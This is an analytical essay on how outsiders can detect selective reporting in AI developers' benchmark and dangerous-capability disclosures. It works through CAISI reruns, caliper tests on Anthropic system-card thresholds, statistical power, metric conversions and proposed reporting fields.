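A developer's published scores can all hold up when rerun and still make a model look too capable overall if the developer chose the benchmarks. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is an example. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to make V4 Pro look bad.

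V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, with 90% against 91%, but scored 44% against 60% on PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. DeepSeek can't be blamed for leaving out PortBench, because CAISI built it and keeps it private. A developer that had trained its model heavily on public benchmarks, or on tasks like them, would produce the same pattern without hiding any results. CAISI's findings are therefore good evidence that DeepSeek's list of benchmarks made its model look better than it is, but weaker evidence that DeepSeek chose the list for that reason.

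To count omissions, an analyst needs to know what a full list of benchmarks would contain, and AI developers have not agreed on one. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced new models in 2025. Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, covers 139 releases and 231 benchmarks. Of those benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 in only one release. Even the most common, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed.

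The dataset does not cover system cards, so it cannot show what developers left out of them. Developers usually report safety results in those cards, so they may have run safety tests even though none of the 231 benchmarks is a safety benchmark.

With so little overlap, most missing benchmarks are not evidence of selective reporting. The developer may never have run the test, or may consider it too easy to be useful. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company dropped that benchmark after finding that all the leading models it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory.

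An omission is more suspicious when the developer reported the same benchmark for its previous model, its rivals still report it, and no one has found a flaw in it. A poor score in third-party testing would add to the suspicion, but it would not prove that the developer had run the test and seen the result. A developer that skips a benchmark because it expects a bad score is not reporting selectively in the strict sense, although readers get much the same false impression.

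Third-party scores also allow a simple statistical test. Suppose a developer reports 8 of 12 widely used benchmarks. An outside laboratory runs all 12 on the developer's model and its main rival, then ranks the benchmarks by how well the model did against the rival. If the developer had chosen the four missing benchmarks at random, the probability that they would be the bottom four in this ranking is 1 in 495, because there are 495 ways to choose 4 benchmarks from 12.

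This test needs no thresholds or assumptions about the spread of true scores, but it does assume that an honest developer would have been equally likely to omit any four of the benchmarks. An honest developer that left out all its agent benchmarks because they were expensive to run could therefore fail the test if its model happened to be weak at them.

Disclosures sometimes leave out a whole category of evaluation. Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or refusal of dangerous requests. CAISI's own tests indicated that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model (one whose files the public can download) at its release. No analysis of Z.ai's published scores could have revealed this.

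### Why dangerous-capability results are harder to check

Anyone can obtain GPQA Diamond and pay to run a model on it, but many dangerous-capability evaluations are secret because publishing the questions could help attackers and would let the answers leak into training data. Others are trials with human participants, which are slow and expensive to repeat.

Outside laboratories also have trouble getting a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests. CAISI had better access than most, and ran its capability tests on versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards switched off. But those versions still had their refusal training, whereas Anthropic's own biological evaluations include versions without it.

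Poor access is especially harmful in dangerous-capability evaluations, where developers have an incentive to report low scores. An outside laboratory with worse settings may make honest developers look as if they inflated their results on a product benchmark, but on a dangerous-capability evaluation it may make an understated score look accurate. Suppose a model could score 55% with good elicitation, but the developer makes little effort and reports 38%, just below a rule-out threshold of 40%. An outside laboratory that keeps running into refusals might then get 30% and appear to confirm that the model lacks the capability. If the laboratory instead scored well above the developer, that would be strong evidence that the developer's score was too low, because worse access could not explain the difference.

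Developers sometimes give outside evaluators special access before release, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that system cards often mention these evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. Some evaluators publish more themselves. When they do not, the developer can choose which third-party results to report, just as it can with its own.

### Lists fixed in advance, and audits

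Readers would have to guess much less if developers published a complete list of planned evaluations before running them, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. Each entry would list the model version, settings, number of runs, metric and any threshold. If the list had 12 entries and the system card had nine results, readers would know that three were missing. If the developer had committed to reporting the average of five runs, it could not quietly report the best one instead.

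A developer could still get around advance registration by running an evaluation privately and registering it only after seeing a good result. It could also register only the tests it expected to go well, or make a poor attempt at eliciting a dangerous ability. Advance registration seems to be very rare in AI so far. Reuel and colleagues' database has a field for a link to a registered plan, and it is empty for all 635 benchmarks, though this may partly reflect the database's sources.

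An auditor with access to the developer's internal records could detect private runs. Complete records would show when each run took place, which snapshot it used and what it scored. By comparing them with the system card and asking about every discrepancy, the auditor could find a best-of-five score or a dropped evaluation even with only one card to check. This would also help the auditor distinguish a rerun that fixed a real fault from one that followed a disappointing score, which no outside measurement can do.

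Such audits are still voluntary in the United States. Six large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists audits by an external firm among their commitments.

Illinois will be the first state to require audits. From 1 January 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year. Wilson Sonsini says they must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents they have published. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, they must also publish a high-level summary of the auditor's report within 30 days. California and New York have no equivalent requirement.

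But the Illinois audit may not cover selective reporting. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as an audit of compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. An auditor might only confirm that a developer carried out the assessments it had promised, without comparing every run with the published scores. Developers could bring selective reporting within the audit by promising in their frameworks to publish the result of every planned evaluation. A missing result would then breach the framework, and the auditor would have to report the breach.

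## How few results there are: a caliper test on one system card

Outsiders cannot yet compare a developer's internal records with its published scores, so a test for selective reporting has to rely on the system card alone. The Claude Opus 4.5 card of November 2025 is unusually well suited to this because Anthropic stated a numeric threshold for each of 20 dangerous-capability results. Only seven or eight of those results are close enough to their thresholds for a caliper test to use.

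### The scores and their thresholds

The table lists all 20. The last column gives the distance from the threshold as a percentage of the threshold. A plus sign means the model did better than the threshold, so it looked more capable. A minus sign means it looked less capable, which a self-serving developer would prefer. An asterisk marks measures of error, where a lower number means a more capable model.

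| Evaluation | Score | Threshold | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First virology task | 0.845 | 0.8 (rule-in) | +5.6% |
| Second virology task | 0.912 | 0.8 (rule-in) | +14% |
| Virology questions | 0.477 | 0.221 | +116% |
| Biology questions | 0.524 | 0.14 | +274% |
| Biology data analysis | 0.732 | 0.623 | +17% |
| Expert uplift, ratio of scores | 1.97 | 2 | −1.5% |
| Expert uplift, critical errors* | 5.8 | 4.5 | −29% |
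| SWE-bench hard subset | 21 of 45 | 50% | −6.7% |
| Code-speed task | 252× | 100× | +152% |
| Easier forecasting task* | 5.66 | 5.8 | +2.4% |
| Harder forecasting task* | 5.71 | 5.3 | −7.7% |
| Text-based task | 0.975 | 0.9 | +8.3% |
| Model-training speed | 16.5× | 4× | +313% |
| Walking-robot task, version 1 | 19.48 | 12 | +62% |
| Walking-robot task, version 2 | 19.16 | 12 | +60% |
| Compiler, basic tests | 93.7% | 90% | +4.1% |
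| Compiler, complex tests | 69.4% | 90% | −23% |
| Research suite | 0.604 | 0.6 | +0.7% |
| Staff survey, median speed-up | 2× | 3× | −33% |
| Staff survey, "could replace a junior researcher" | 0 of 18 | half | −100% |

The expert-uplift ratio compares the average score of experts who had the model with that of experts who had only the internet. The two virology tasks also have a rule-out threshold of 0.5, which the model passed by a wide margin.

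Other evaluations on the card are harder to use. In the biology section, Anthropic gives the human baselines for four multiple-choice tests and the thresholds for six computing tasks only in charts, so an analyst would have to measure the charts to estimate them. The cyberattack evaluations have scores but no thresholds, because the company's policy did not set a capability threshold for cyberattacks.

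### The count

Three results fall within 10% of the threshold on the low-capability side: the uplift ratio of 1.97, the 21 of 45 programming problems and the error of 5.71 on the harder forecasting task. Four fall within 10% on the other side: the research suite, the text-based task, the first virology task and the easier forecasting task.

The compiler's basic tests are in the band too. This coding leaves them out because Anthropic based its verdict on the complex tests, where the model fell well short of 90%. Another analyst could reasonably include them.

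If honest results are equally likely to land on either side, the probability of three or more favourable results out of seven is

1 − (1 + 7 + 21)/2⁷ = 99/128 ≈ 0.77

The figures 1, 7 and 21 are the numbers of ways to get zero, one and two favourable results out of seven. Under honest reporting, a split at least this favourable would occur about three times in four. Adding the compiler's basic tests changes the split to three favourable results out of eight and raises the p-value to 0.86.

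The test neither establishes nor rules out selection. The counts show no bunching on the low side, but seven results could hardly have revealed it. Even six of the seven falling on that side would have given a p-value of 0.0625.

The two results closest to their thresholds fall on opposite sides. The uplift ratio was 1.97, just below its threshold of 2, and the research suite score was 0.604, just above its threshold of 0.6. The uplift ratio alone might well make a reader suspicious, but Anthropic also published the research suite score and stated that the model had narrowly passed that threshold. A rerun could easily have brought the score below 0.6.

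The ratio of 1.97 is also less certain than it looks. The experts who used Opus 4.5 averaged 0.668, which implies about 0.339 for the control group. In the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave that group's average as 0.61 instead of 0.668. If the control group's score stayed the same, the ratio drops to 1.80, at the edge of the 10% band. A small revision to one trial could therefore remove one of only three results on the favourable side.

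### What the analyst has to decide

Several of the scores are from the best of multiple runs. On the text-based task, the best run scored 0.975, but the mean was below the threshold of 0.9. Using the mean would move this result to the favourable side, making the count four out of seven (p = 0.50). If the mean was below 0.81, the result would fall outside the band and the count would be three out of six (p = 0.66). The first virology task and both forecasting tasks also have best-run scores, so their results could move too.

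The staff survey has a similar problem. The median participant estimated that the model doubled their productivity, well under the 3× threshold. The mean estimate was a 220% improvement, or 3.2×, just over it. Anthropic defined the threshold in terms of the median, so an analyst should use the median. But a developer that chose between the two after seeing the answers could have decided whether the result crossed the threshold.

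Next, the analyst has to decide whether to include rule-in thresholds. Leaving out the first virology task gives three favourable results out of six. A better reason to drop it than its label is that its threshold of 0.8 relates to AI Safety Level 3, a set of safeguards Anthropic was already applying to the model, so a score above 0.8 had little consequence for the company. The programming problems also served as a checkpoint for that level. If the analyst keeps only results that bear on the next level up, where a high score could have brought new obligations, two out of five are favourable and the p-value is 0.81.

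The width of the band changes the count again:

| Band on each side | Low-capability side | High-capability side | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 3 | 4 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 3 | 6 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 5 | 6 | 0.73 |

None of these widths gives a significant result, but an accuser might still get one by combining choices that are each defensible on their own. Suppose the mean scores on the text-based task and both forecasting tasks were all on the low-capability side of their thresholds and within 10% of them. The accuser could use those means, ignore rule-in thresholds, and drop the research suite because Anthropic calls the line between weak and strong performance on it subjective. That would leave five results, all favourable, with a p-value of 0.031.

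A defender of the company could just as freely choose best scores, a 5% band and the compiler's basic tests, which give one favourable result out of four and a p-value of 0.94.

The analyst can use best or mean scores, include or exclude rule-in thresholds, include or exclude basic compiler tests, and choose among five widths, which already makes 40 versions of the test. The p-value keeps its stated meaning only if the analyst picks one version before looking at the scores. Nobody fixed the choices in this example before the card came out, so the 0.77 illustrates the method and is not a finding about Anthropic.

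The remedy is to write the rules before the next card appears. They should specify the favourable side, the width of the band, which score to use when the card gives more than one, which threshold to use when there are two, and how to treat several results from one evaluation. They should also specify how to measure distance, since a percentage of the threshold is a crude substitute for standard errors. An analyst can work out the rules on an old card, publish them, and apply them unchanged to a new one.

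### How many results the test would need

Four favourable results out of four give a p-value of 0.5⁴, or 0.0625. Five out of five give 0.031, so five results, all on one side, are the fewest that can be significant at the 5% level.

The test is much less likely to reach that level when the selection is only partial. If a developer withholds half of its unfavourable results near the thresholds, two thirds of the published ones will be favourable on average. With seven results, the test detects this only if all seven are favourable, which happens with probability (2/3)⁷, or about 6%. If the developer withholds three quarters of its unfavourable results, four fifths of the published ones will be favourable on average, and the test will still miss the selection about 79% of the time.

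| Results in the band | Favourable results needed | Power if two thirds are favourable | Power if four fifths are favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 13% | 33% |
| 7 | 7 | 6% | 21% |
| 8 | 7 | 20% | 50% |
| 20 | 15 | 30% | 80% |
| 54 | 34 | 77% | over 99% |

The test's power falls as the number of results rises from five to seven because the counts are whole numbers. With seven results, all seven must fall on the predicted side of the threshold to reach significance, which is much stricter than the 5% standard requires. With eight, one can fall on the other side.

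Researchers usually aim for 80% power. The standard approximation for the number of results needed, if two thirds are favourable, is

n = [(1.645 × √(½ × ½) + 0.842 × √(⅔ × ⅓)) / (⅔ − ½)]² ≈ 54

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. The exact power is 77% with 54 results and 81% with 58. The Opus 4.5 card has about an eighth of the results that this would take.

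### Three estimates out of 291

A much larger collection can also have too few results near the significance threshold for a caliper test. In *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning*, Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 291 estimates from 42 studies of how much school pupils fell behind during the pandemic. A learning loss is a negative effect, so the threshold for significance was a test statistic of −1.96. Only three estimates had test statistics within 0.10 of it. Two were on the non-significant side, the opposite of what selective reporting of learning losses would produce, but three estimates can't support a conclusion either way.

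So few estimates were near the threshold because most of the studies were very large. The median sample size was 50,000 pupils, and half of the estimates were at least 11 standard errors from zero, so they needed no adjustment to pass 1.96. Many results on the Opus 4.5 card are also far from their thresholds.

Luskova and colleagues tried ten band widths and published the count for each. At 0.40, 11 of 16 estimates were on the significant side, a result that was significant only at the 10% level. At 0.50, 11 of 18 were, and the result was not significant even at that level. An author who published only one band could have hinted at manipulation by choosing 0.40 or denied it by choosing 0.10.

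They could also use methods that draw on the whole collection, because all 291 estimates measured the same kind of effect on a common scale. Some of these methods detected signs of selective reporting that the caliper test had missed, and their preferred methods reduced the average loss slightly, from 0.14 to 0.12 standard deviations. A system-card analyst can't use these methods because the evaluations on a system card measure many different abilities.

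### What other cards add

Pooling cards gives more results. The counts below are for four of Anthropic's cards and one Google DeepMind report, using the same 10% band and coding as before. The Opus 5 figures come from the biology section of its card.

| Model | Date | Scores with numeric thresholds | In the band | Low side | High side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 20 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
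| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 (biology) | July 2026 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The four Anthropic cards together have 15 results in the band, six of them on the low-capability side, which gives a p-value of 0.85. Even if all 15 were independent, the test would have only about a 21% chance of detecting a developer that withheld half of its unfavourable results. Anthropic published other cards in this period, including those for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, so the total across all its cards is higher.

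The number of usable pairs falls sharply after Opus 4.6. Most had come from the automated AI-research tasks, but by May 2026 Anthropic had stopped publishing results for these tasks because recent models had passed the highest human baselines on many of them. It still described the AI-research threshold numerically, as a sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. But for Opus 4.8 it relied on its earlier verdict on Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and gave no measured acceleration to compare with that threshold.

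Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro gives many scores. The model solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, none of 13 newer and more realistic ones, and 3 of 11 tests of awareness of its own situation. The main text states whether the model reached each "alert threshold", the level that triggers a closer look, but does not give the thresholds as numbers. On automated AI research, for example, the score was "substantially below" the alert threshold, which could mean 20% below or 80%.

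### The same tests on one model after another

The 15 results from Anthropic's cards come from only seven evaluations, if the versions of the forecasting task count as one. Four of the five results in the band for Opus 4.6 came from evaluations that were also in the band for Opus 4.5, and three of those four fell on the same side as before. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 of the 45 programming problems, compared with 21 for Opus 4.5. The best score on the text-based task was 0.975 for both models, and the score on the research suite rose only from 0.604 to 0.6124.

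When two models are tested on the same questions, with the same threshold and similar prompts and tools, their scores will often fall on the same side of that threshold. If 24 of the 45 programming problems are too hard for the current generation, each new model will score 21 until one is substantially better. Treating these scores as independent would count the difficulty of the test several times as evidence about the developer.

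A rough correction is available. If m models take the same test and the outcomes for any two of them have correlation r, the m results carry about as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth about 1.7 independent results. However many models take the test, the figure never exceeds 1/r, which in this case is two. Seven evaluations could then never be worth more than 14 independent results, far short of 54. To get a useful sample, analysts need more kinds of evaluation or more developers, and waiting for the next few models from one company will not do much.

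The first virology task is an extreme case. Anthropic's cards give scores of 0.845 for Opus 4.5, 0.79 for Opus 4.6, 0.81 for Mythos Preview and 0.77 for Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reported 0.802 for Opus 5. All five are within 10% of the 0.8 threshold. A caliper test would count them as five results, two favourable and three not, but they all come from one task and one company's way of running it.

An analyst who goes by the numbers has to put the 0.79 on the low-capability side of the 0.8 threshold. Anthropic described it as being at the threshold and counted the threshold as met, which is the less flattering interpretation. It could easily have claimed credit for staying below 0.8, although little depended on the classification because the model already had the safeguards for that level.

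### When the verdict rests on a survey

For Opus 4.6, most of the automated AI-research tasks no longer helped to rule out a dangerous level of ability, and Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to its tools. Unlike the survey for Opus 4.5, this one had no threshold fixed in advance. The company said only that it would expect many yes answers if a model had reached that level of ability.

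Eleven of the 16 thought replacement unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought it already possible. Several of the five who thought it likely or already possible had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this view, so the company contacted all five to clarify. It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different standard or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as 0 out of 16. It described no similar follow-up with the 11 who had given the reassuring answer.

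Checking only the unwelcome answers can move a result in just one direction, as rerunning an evaluation only after a bad score does. Checking a surprising answer is reasonable, though, and five out of 16 would still have been under the limit of half that Anthropic used for Opus 4.5. Readers know about the follow-up because Anthropic described it. A caliper test would not have detected it, because the survey had no numeric threshold.

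## Whether unlike metrics can be put on one scale

The counts on Anthropic's cards measured closeness as a percentage of each threshold. This is easy to calculate, but pooling different evaluations makes sense only if the same percentage distance means roughly the same thing for each. Researchers who study journal articles rarely face this problem, because the articles report test statistics or the numbers needed to calculate them. System cards report pass rates, speed-ups, errors, best-of-five scores, survey medians and verdicts in words, usually with no standard error.

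### The conversion, on 45 programming problems

The nearest equivalent for a system card is z, the caliper test's measure of how many standard errors a score is from its threshold. Claude Opus 4.5's programming result is one of the few that convert easily. The model solved 21 of 45 problems, or 46.7%, and the threshold was 50%. The standard error for 45 problems is about 7.45 percentage points, so z is −3.33/7.45, or about −0.45. The gap is small enough that a slightly easier set of 45 problems could have put the model above the threshold.

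This treats the 45 problems as a sample from a larger supply of similar ones. But Anthropic set the threshold as an average pass rate above 50% over ten trials on "these 45 problems". If only those problems matter, chance error comes only from differences between runs. Suppose the model always solves 17 of the problems, never solves 20 and solves the other eight half the time. It will solve 21 per run on average, and the average pass rate over ten runs will have a standard error of one percentage point. On that reading, z is about −3.4.

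Both answers are valid, but for different kinds of suspected selection. A developer that reruns a test gets the same questions each time, so the run-to-run error shows how much it could gain by trying again, and at −3.4 it could gain almost nothing. A developer that chooses which problems to include can exploit the larger error. Changing the prompt or the tools can move a score by several percentage points, however long the test is. On a 1,000-question test with a threshold of 50%, a prompt that adds five points moves the score by more than three standard errors, which could carry it across a caliper band extending one standard error on each side of the threshold.

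The analyst also has to know how many runs a score is based on. Anthropic does not say whether 21 comes from one run or is a rounded average of ten. Its figure of 21.24 for Opus 4.6 cannot be a plain average of ten runs, because the average of ten whole numbers has at most one decimal place.

### Percentages and standard errors disagree

The table compares the two measures of distance on the programming result and on two invented tests.

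| Test | Threshold | Score | Distance as a percentage of the threshold | Distance in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 problems (Opus 4.5) | 50% | 46.7% | −6.7% | −0.45 |
| 1,000 questions | 50% | 47% | −6.0% | −1.90 |
| 200 questions | 5% | 4% | −20% | −0.65 |

The 1,000-question score is the closest to its threshold by percentage but the furthest in standard errors. A 10% band would include the 45-problem and 1,000-question tests, while a band of one standard error would include the 45-problem and 200-question tests.

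A worse fault of percentages is that they depend on whether the developer counts successes or failures. Opus 4.5's compiler passed 93.7% of the basic tests, which is 4.1% above the threshold of 90%, but its failure rate of 6.3% is 37% below the equivalent limit of 10%. A 10% band would therefore include the result only if the developer counted successes. Speed-ups have a similar problem. Training code that runs 16.5 times as fast is 313% above a threshold of 4, but its running time is only 76% below the equivalent limit. Counting failures instead of successes only reverses the sign of z.

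Near a threshold, z also changes fairly little if the analyst transforms the scale, for example by taking logarithms, because the distance and the standard error change by about the same factor. Comparisons of raw scores depend more on the scale. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares six models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A slope of 1 would mean that the new test shifted every score by the same amount. The slope was 1.31 on ordinary percentages, 0.98 on a log-odds scale and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. Six models give only rough estimates, but an analyst free to choose the scale could have reported a simple shift using log-odds or a large distortion using logarithms.

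None of this makes z a measure of ability, but a caliper test does not need one.

### What blocks the conversion elsewhere

Of the 20 results with thresholds on the Opus 4.5 card, only two come with enough numbers in the text to compute z directly: the programming score and a staff survey. None of the 18 staff surveyed thought the model could replace a junior researcher, against a limit of half, which gives a z of −4.2. Even the counts Anthropic gives can be unclear. The card describes 22 cryptography challenges but charts results out of 18, and describes four network challenges but charts results out of six.

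A missing item count does not always matter. The model scored 0.524 on the biology questions against a threshold of 0.14, which is more than one standard error away for any plausible number of questions. The result for the compiler's basic tests depends on how many there were, which Anthropic does not report. If each test were an independent pass or fail, the score would be within one standard error of the threshold with 65 tests or fewer, but not with more.

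Knowing the number of tests would not be enough either, because one bug in a compiler can make it fail many tests at once. The correction for successive models taking one test applies here too. If there were 500 basic tests, with a correlation of 0.05 between every pair, they would give as much information as about 19 independent tests, and the score would be only half a standard error above the threshold. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the correction to safety tests with many prompts written from each template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts.

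Weighted averages pose a similar problem. The research suite's score of 0.604 combines tasks that have different weights and allow partial credit, and Anthropic publishes neither the weights nor the individual task scores. If one of ten tasks carried half the weight and the other nine shared the rest equally, the average would be about as reliable as an unweighted average of 3.6 tasks. The analyst does not need these details here, because the score is within one standard error of its 0.6 threshold unless the standard error is below 0.004.

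Best scores are a bigger obstacle. The two virology tasks have the same thresholds, but Anthropic reports the best of five scores for one and "pass@5", the chance of at least one success in five attempts, for the other. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, a model needs a success rate of only 27.5% per attempt to reach 80% on pass@5. On pass@30, which the cyberattack challenges use, a model with a 5% success rate would score 79%. Converting a best score back to an average requires knowing the spread between runs, because the expected gain from reporting the best of several runs is known only in units of that spread.

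Survey medians are easier to put on a common scale. A median below 3× means that at least half of the staff estimated less than 3×, so the result could be restated as the number out of 18 who estimated 3× or more. Anthropic reported that nine staff estimated at least a doubling of productivity, but did not publish how many estimated at least a tripling.

Google, by contrast, reports uncertainty but not the threshold's value. Its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) shows 95% confidence intervals for results on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and a quarter of an interval's width is roughly one standard error. But the report describes the early-warning threshold only as "a specific average score", so an analyst can't calculate how many standard errors a result is from it.

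### How far a change of metric can move a result

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI-research evaluation, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow the model several attempts. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives the corrected average on RE-Bench as 0.73, on a scale where 1 is a good human-written solution. It attributes the correction to the use of a method from METR, the organisation that created the test. The text of the same card still puts the model at roughly 10% to 30% of human expert performance on average.

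This revision made the model look more capable, so it is hardly evidence of self-serving selection. Google maintained that the model had not reached the alert threshold. But if the threshold were 0.5, the model would be below it on one metric and above it on the other, and readers cannot tell whether Google changed the threshold along with the metric. The phrase "several attempts" also leaves open how many attempts there are and how long each one lasts. *Gemini 2.5* mentions a total budget of 32 hours, which would cover four runs of eight hours or 64 runs of half an hour, and the best result could differ a lot between the two.

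Anthropic moved in the other direction. It had planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably improve a 10% success rate easily. By June 2025, according to Stein-Perlman, it was giving models one attempt at AI-research tasks. If the pass mark is 50% of tasks and all tasks are equally hard, a model needs to succeed on 6.7% of its attempts under the ten-try rule, compared with 50% when it gets one try. By November the practice had changed again, and the Opus 4.5 card reported best scores on several such tasks.

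No formula can convert one of these metrics into the other from averages alone. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of single attempts. If it has a 10% chance at every task, it will solve about 65% of the tasks at least once in ten tries. If it always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, it will still solve only 10% of the tasks in ten tries.

The answer format can also affect whether one model appears better than another. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives the example of a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% when they had to pick a single answer. In the harder format, which requires every correct option and no wrong ones, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

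Two teams can also get very different scores from the same model. On part of RE-Bench, METR got 0.51 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Anthropic got 0.21, though Anthropic cautioned that the figures were not directly comparable. On one set of cyberattack tests, outside researchers raised a Meta model's score from 5% to 100% with better elicitation. Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, so they are not evidence of how much scores usually differ.

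### What developers leave out

With enough detail, an analyst could undo many of these differences. STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, asks developers to state the number of questions, give representative statistics such as the mean or maximum, and say which results would rule a capability in or out. Reed and colleagues applied it to the chemistry and biology benchmarks in three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully met eight of 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another eight. None met the remaining seven, which included a full account of elicitation and a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

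Individual evaluations scored lower than these totals suggest. The best-documented evaluation in the Claude report met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and the best-documented one in the Gemini report met five of 19. On the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a baseline but no intervals. Developers often use the human baseline as the threshold, and calculating z would then require both, so none of the three companies had published enough to calculate it. All three scorers had helped to write STREAM, but they let the companies dispute the scores before publication. They had picked reports that were detailed by the standards of the time, so a typical report would probably have scored lower.

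The wider public record is even less complete. Reuel and colleagues examined 50,461 records, each for one model on one metric of one benchmark, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the run. The limit on answer length was missing from 95.6% of the records, and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, was missing from 93.9%. For 180 pairings of model and benchmark reported by both the developer and a third party, the third parties' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers' contained none.

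Those percentages describe only what the database records, and it may lack settings that a developer published in a footnote. They also concern the information needed to repeat an evaluation, which differs from the information needed to test it for selective reporting. An analyst can compute z without knowing the temperature, and a record that lists every setting may still omit the number of questions used to compute z.

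In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave an exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harmful output, and none that gave the correlation between responses. For Claude 2, for example, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and its card reports that the model produced a response worse than a standard refusal for four of the prompts. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt, which has a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience.

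### The few fields a test needs

Kaur proposes a 22-field template for reporting null results, in which a safety test finds no harmful output. The fields include the exact counts, the unit treated as one trial, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation between those responses, and the smallest effect the test was meant to detect, fixed in advance. Tests for selective reporting could work with a shorter list.

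| Test | What the developer would need to publish |
|---|---|
| Caliper test | Score and threshold on the same metric, number of tasks, attempts per task, and a standard error that allows for correlation |
| Excess-significance test | The same, plus a list of all planned evaluations and an earlier or third-party score for each |
| P-curve | Exact numbers of successes and independent tasks |
| Check for best-of-several reporting | Number of runs and model versions, with the mean and spread as well as the best score |
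| Comparison with a third-party score | Model version, prompt, tools and settings, and results for each question |

The date on which the developer fixed each threshold belongs on the list as well.

Much of this would follow from one addition: the number of times the model solved each task. For 45 problems with ten attempts each, that is 45 whole numbers between 0 and 10. From them an analyst could calculate the average, the standard error for a fixed set of problems and the standard error for a sample of problems. The numbers would also show how the result changes with the number of attempts allowed. If the model solved a task c times in n attempts, the chance that k of those attempts, picked at random, include at least one success is

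1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two successes in ten attempts and k = 5, the chance is 0.78. The numbers would reveal no questions or answers, so developers could publish them even for secret biology tests. They would not expose runs that the developer had discarded.

These tests would still not apply to conclusions stated in words, but readers can check some of those conclusions against published scores. One example is Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.

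## Honest reasons for scores to lie near a threshold

Every test for selective reporting compares the published results with the distribution that honest reporting would produce. An analyst who gets that distribution wrong will accuse honest developers or miss dishonest ones. Journal authors cannot change the 0.05 significance level, which researchers settled on long before most of the studies that now use it. AI developers, however, set their own evaluation thresholds, often knowing how their earlier models scored, and they can later revise a threshold or stop running the evaluation. These choices can put honestly reported scores close to a threshold and keep dishonestly reported ones away from it.

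### Thresholds just ahead of the models

Once models exceed a rule-out threshold, the test can no longer rule anything out. If models are years away from reaching it, the developer learns almost nothing new from running the test. Developers therefore have good reason to pick a threshold slightly beyond what their current models can do, and the next few models will then tend to score just below the threshold.

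Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses alert thresholds to warn that a model might reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. If the critical level corresponds to a score of 60% on some test, and models typically gain 10 points between assessments, the alert threshold has to be 50% or lower. Google says it may adjust these thresholds if faster progress makes the safety buffer too small, which would normally mean lowering them towards the scores of current models.

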